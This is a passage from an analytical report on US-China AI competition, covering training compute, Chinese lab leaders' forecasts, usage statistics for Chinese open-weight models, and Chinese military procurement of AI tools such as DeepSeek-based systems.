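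This can be reconciled with Epoch AI's claim that computing power is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier by separating experiments from final training. Kaplan also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If Anthropic's final runs are fairly small, most of its large computing budget must have gone on serving users and on the experiments that produce better algorithms.

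Kaplan's figures make it less plausible that China trails because it lacks the resources for a large enough final training run. The leaders' secrecy therefore matters more, because a Chinese laboratory that learned Anthropic's methods would probably have the resources to use them. Export controls still matter, because a laboratory that has to discover those methods itself needs chips to test them.

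The figures may not apply to other American companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Anthropic also wants regulators to apply their rules to models trained with a tenth as much computing power as before, and evidence that strong models need less computing power supports that proposal. But the company disclosed a commercial secret to make the point, and it would gain little by understating the number.

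Inference may come to matter as much as experiments. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Epoch AI similarly argues that a company that can run more copies of a better model can speed up its research more than its competitors can. If AI does speed up research in this way, a shortage of chips for running models will also slow the development of the next model, and Chinese chips that are good enough for inference will become more valuable.

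### What Chinese laboratory leaders expect

At the AGI-Next meeting, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. According to Liu, Lin called even 20% "already very optimistic". He pointed to the shortage of chips and to the enormous computing power American companies were putting into next-generation research.

Tang Jie of Z.ai told the same meeting that the gap might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. Anthropic's early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview is one example. But unreleased models widen the gap only if the delay before release is growing, and Tang gave no figures.

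Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He compared AI with electric vehicles, in which China had caught up and then moved ahead. He agreed that China needed better chips, but he worried more about a shortage of people willing to take risks on new approaches. eWeek quotes him as saying that Chinese researchers are experts at "extracting as much as possible from as few GPUs as possible" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes).

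These opinions come from people who could see their own companies' budgets, and Lin and Tang had little commercial reason to call their companies' prospects poor, though they may have hoped to persuade Beijing to allow more imports or to spend more on research. Lin was also answering a question about overtaking, which is much harder than staying a few months behind. Six months later, Kimi K3 was close behind but not ahead, which is compatible with his estimate.

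Yao's explanation and Lin's are hard to tell apart. A laboratory that can run only a few large experiments will use them on ideas that are likely to work, and from outside this looks like a lack of daring. One test would be what a Chinese company does when it gets many more chips. If it mostly trains larger versions of known designs, Yao is probably right about the culture.

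## Use in practice: downloads, customers and military purchases

Chinese open-weight models can spread widely even when their developers are short of chips. Records of their use show which models people chose for real work, but are weaker evidence of capability because people also choose a model for its price.

### What the usage figures count

Chinese models lead on two widely quoted measures: share of downloads from Hugging Face and share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to whichever model the user picks.

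| Measure | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Chinese models, about 41% over a year | Each time someone fetches a model's files | Closed models, and how much anyone uses a model afterwards |
| Models built on Alibaba's Qwen | Over 100,000 by the end of 2025 | Adapted versions uploaded to Hugging Face | Versions that companies keep private |
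| OpenRouter traffic | Chinese models, about 66% in July 2026 | Tokens that pass through one marketplace | Direct purchases from developers, and models people run themselves |
| Weekly users in China | Doubao 155 million, DeepSeek 81.6 million | People who use the chatbot in a given week | How much they use it, and for what |

The download share and the user numbers come from Wang, who took them from Hugging Face and a Reuters report. The Qwen figure comes from Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. The OpenRouter share comes from Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026), which warns that data from one platform do not cover all use.

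Nobody can download Claude or GPT-6, so the best American models don't appear in the Hugging Face figures. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since a hosting company may download a model once and serve a million people, while an automated test may fetch a small model hundreds of times a day. At the end of 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models with over three billion parameters were Chinese, according to Luong, and first place went to a small ByteDance model that writes captions for videos. The 100,000 models built on Qwen include compressed copies, so many of them add no new ability, but the number still shows that developers find Qwen convenient to adapt.

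OpenRouter is closer to a measure of actual use, but it attracts people who want to compare models and prices. A company that has settled on Claude will often buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. If OpenRouter carried 2% of the world's traffic and Chinese models had 20% of the rest, their overall share would be 21%, even with 66% of OpenRouter's traffic. Shares on the platform also change quickly. Gul reports that Xiaomi, best known for phones, reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year of releasing its first models.

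A larger share of traffic also doesn't necessarily bring a larger share of income. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although Artificial Analysis gave them the same score. If all the Chinese and American models on OpenRouter were priced at those rates, the Chinese models would have two-thirds of the two groups' combined traffic but one-third of their revenue.

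American companies don't offer their chatbots in China, so the Chinese user numbers show that people there want AI, but not that they would prefer ByteDance's Doubao to ChatGPT. Worldwide, ChatGPT is far ahead of other consumer AI products. Wang cites an investment firm's ranking in which ChatGPT's website has about 2.7 times the traffic of the runner-up, Google's Gemini.

Named customers are better evidence than market shares because we know what they use the models for. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots, and Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 in its cloud catalogue. An investor at Andreessen Horowitz gave a rough personal estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models.

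### Does spread matter more than the top score?

Luong argues in detail that it may. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and every laboratory can learn from the results. Factories, warehouses and robot makers then use cheap models, producing data that nobody could collect from the web and that improves the next models. Small models are central to this argument. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Such models need few advanced chips, so American export controls have little effect on this part of the competition.

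The weakest step is getting data from users back to the developer. An open-weight model running in a factory sends no data to its developer, so Alibaba learns little from a factory's use of Qwen unless the factory chooses to share. China's data laws also restrict sharing. Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote in 2025 that the country's good data was scattered, and called this a leading bottleneck for its models.

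It is also unclear how much factory data would help a general model. In one of Luong's examples, AI inspection at a factory in Guangdong cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Thousands of such projects would be worth a lot to Chinese industry, but training a model on pictures of faulty parts does little to improve its ability to write software or plan research. The argument therefore supports a forecast of who will profit from AI better than a forecast of who will build the most capable system.

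Practical use may matter more than technical progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, Lohn (2026) argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic or military benefit unless the winner can turn its lead into one. Leading in downloads likewise guarantees no such benefit without a way to turn that lead into one.

The main counterargument is that some jobs need the most capable model available, whatever it costs. A hypothetical comparison of two jobs shows when this is likely. In both jobs, the leading model costs 30 times as much as the cheap one.

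| Job | Model | Price | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a customer's message | Cheap | $0.01 | 3% | $5 | $0.16 |
| Sorting a customer's message | Leading | $0.30 | 2% | $5 | $0.40 |
| Rewriting a large program | Cheap | $1 | 60% | $200 | $121 |
| Rewriting a large program | Leading | $30 | 20% | $200 | $70 |

The cheap model is the better choice for the first job because both models nearly always succeed and a mistake costs little. The leading model is the better choice for the second because its price is small compared with the cost of the cheap model's failures.

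The users Wang quotes are happy with Chinese models for short tasks and private documents, but many return to Claude or GPT when a job involves many files and several hours of work. Some use Claude to make the plan and a small Qwen model to carry it out. A company that works this way adds to Qwen's traffic but still depends on an American model for the hardest part.

Part of the problem is the software around the models. In one bug report, a program cut the number 50306 in a Qwen3 model's output to 503, an error unrelated to the model's ability. Wang expected Chinese models to take one to two more years to catch up on complex coding, and two to four to win the trust of large companies worldwide. Wang made these estimates in June 2026, before Kimi K3, so the coding estimate may be too pessimistic.

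### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their purchase notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studies more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to help find and translate the requests, then read many of them themselves. The sample excludes classified documents and contains no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests were vague or combined several techniques, so the researchers didn't count how many concerned each technique.

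Requests for image recognition were often very specific. Some units wanted to recognise people wearing masks, or to identify a face turned 60 degrees from the camera with up to 97% accuracy. Others wanted to find camouflaged soldiers, follow at least 350 vehicles at once or judge bomb damage from drone pictures. Many requests were for naval software to track ships or pick out submarines from sonar recordings.

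The PLA asked for language tools to translate from English and Ukrainian, summarize foreign news and research, and predict political events. One request described a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Another called for a language model to collect information about people the military might want to influence.

There is less evidence on RL, partly because Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study. One unit wanted a command system that would "support typical deep reinforcement learning algorithms". Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, but Probasco and colleagues don't name the method. RL suits war games, as it suited Tencent's video games, but an agent's performance in a real battle would depend on how accurately its simulator modelled one.

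More recent notices name particular language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices were for DeepSeek systems that would help command groups of unmanned vehicles or work with propaganda systems.

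Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. The PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in that time, so these documents represent a tiny share of its purchases. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found a dozen such tenders and only one that named Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had seen.

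The PLA has also shown interest in models other than DeepSeek's. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives that dates a request for Z.ai's GLM models to October 2024. The PLA has also explored using Kimi and MiniMax models to write software on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

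### Who won the contracts

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined the suppliers using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The table covers the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, and its values include only contracts with a published price.

| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract | A leading winner |
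|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

State-owned companies received most of the money, but the second group won the most contracts (764). iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won contracts including one for a system that processes and translates speech. Among the universities, Northwestern Polytechnical won a contract of about $167,000 for a decision system shared between people and machines, and Harbin Engineering won one to help groups of underwater drones keep formation.

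All the contracts with a published price, including those of one-time winners, came to $535.5 million over two years, less than a thousandth of China's military spending. The number of awards rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

Private companies won most of the contracts Cheung and Lau found for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers built around Huawei chips. A supplier can download and install DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's involvement, so a list of contract winners is a poor guide to which laboratories' models the PLA uses.

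### From a request to a working system

A request shows what a military unit wanted and a contract shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the supplier delivered something useful. Probasco and colleagues make the same point about their data, and think many requests were for trials, since budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months away. Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the two studies collected different notices and the award data has a gap in early 2023.

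In March 2025 a unit in Anhui sought a cyber range (a practice network for attack and defence) that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. It may be for a second range, or the first attempt to buy one may have failed, so a notice alone is weak evidence of a purchase. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

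Evidence of working systems is scarce. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that could drive itself at 50 km/h and ran on DeepSeek, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). Driving at that speed requires fast vision and control software, so DeepSeek's model may have been used for something else, such as interpreting orders. Outsiders can't easily check, because how such weapons work and how widely they are used are state secrets, as OODA Loop's *How China Could Use DeepSeek for an Era of War* notes.

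The better-documented uses are more ordinary. A senior aircraft designer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Chinese police forces, which have bought face recognition for years, use DeepSeek mostly to draft documents, according to Cheung and Lau.

### Which military uses need a frontier system

Most of the uses in these records do not need the most advanced AI models. Recognising a face or a submarine takes a specialised network trained on the right pictures or recordings, and a better language model would hardly help. Translation and routine paperwork need a language model, but one from 2024 can handle much of that work. A lag of four to eight months in general capability makes little difference to any of these uses.

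The models the PLA names are often small or old. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, since DeepSeek released one of that size. At two bytes per parameter, three H100s could hold both models, so a military laboratory can run them without a large data centre.

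A frontier model would be a poor choice for a small drone, even if the PLA had one. Experts at a PLA artillery academy wrote in a Chinese weapons journal that R1 was too big for small unmanned vehicles. They suggested V3 as a more compact alternative, although it has the same number of parameters as R1. They may have been thinking of V3's shorter answers, which save time, or of a smaller model. They also found that V3 reasoned less deeply and was sometimes too aggressive in the targets it recommended.

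That last fault suggests that better models could matter in systems that advise commanders. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants such systems partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Software meant to make up for weak judgement has to be reliable in situations nobody planned for, and Chinese models have done worst on unfamiliar problems and long tasks. But the PLA would also need good information and officers who know when to overrule the software, and it would not get these from a model with a higher benchmark score.

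Cyber operations are the clearest case for having the best model. A practice range can use an older model, because trainees need only a plausible opponent. In a real attack, success depends on what the defender has already found and fixed. If the defender's model is five months ahead, it may have found most of the flaws that the attacker's model can find. Kimi K3's weak results in the joint British and American tests suggest that this difference is large. But many organisations are slow to fix known flaws, and an older model may be enough against them.

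McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading laboratories would also slow the PLA, because the PLA uses their models. Their argument is convincing for future uses that depend on better models, such as cyber attacks. It applies much less to translation or paperwork, because the PLA already has models that can do these jobs, and nobody can take back published weights.

The public record probably understates the PLA's need for frontier systems, because the uses that most need the best model are the least likely to appear in open tenders. A unit with an advanced cyber weapon, for example, would have good reason to keep its purchases secret. The House committees reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between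 the unit and Z.ai, but could not say what the visitors discussed.

A lag in building models also doesn't imply an equal lag in using them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET review of 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many defence experts thought the PLA trailed the American military in putting AI into service. Probasco and colleagues warn that the American companies' lead doesn't guarantee that the PLA is still behind in this. Purchase notices can't settle the question, because they record what the PLA tried to buy, not how well its units use what they have.
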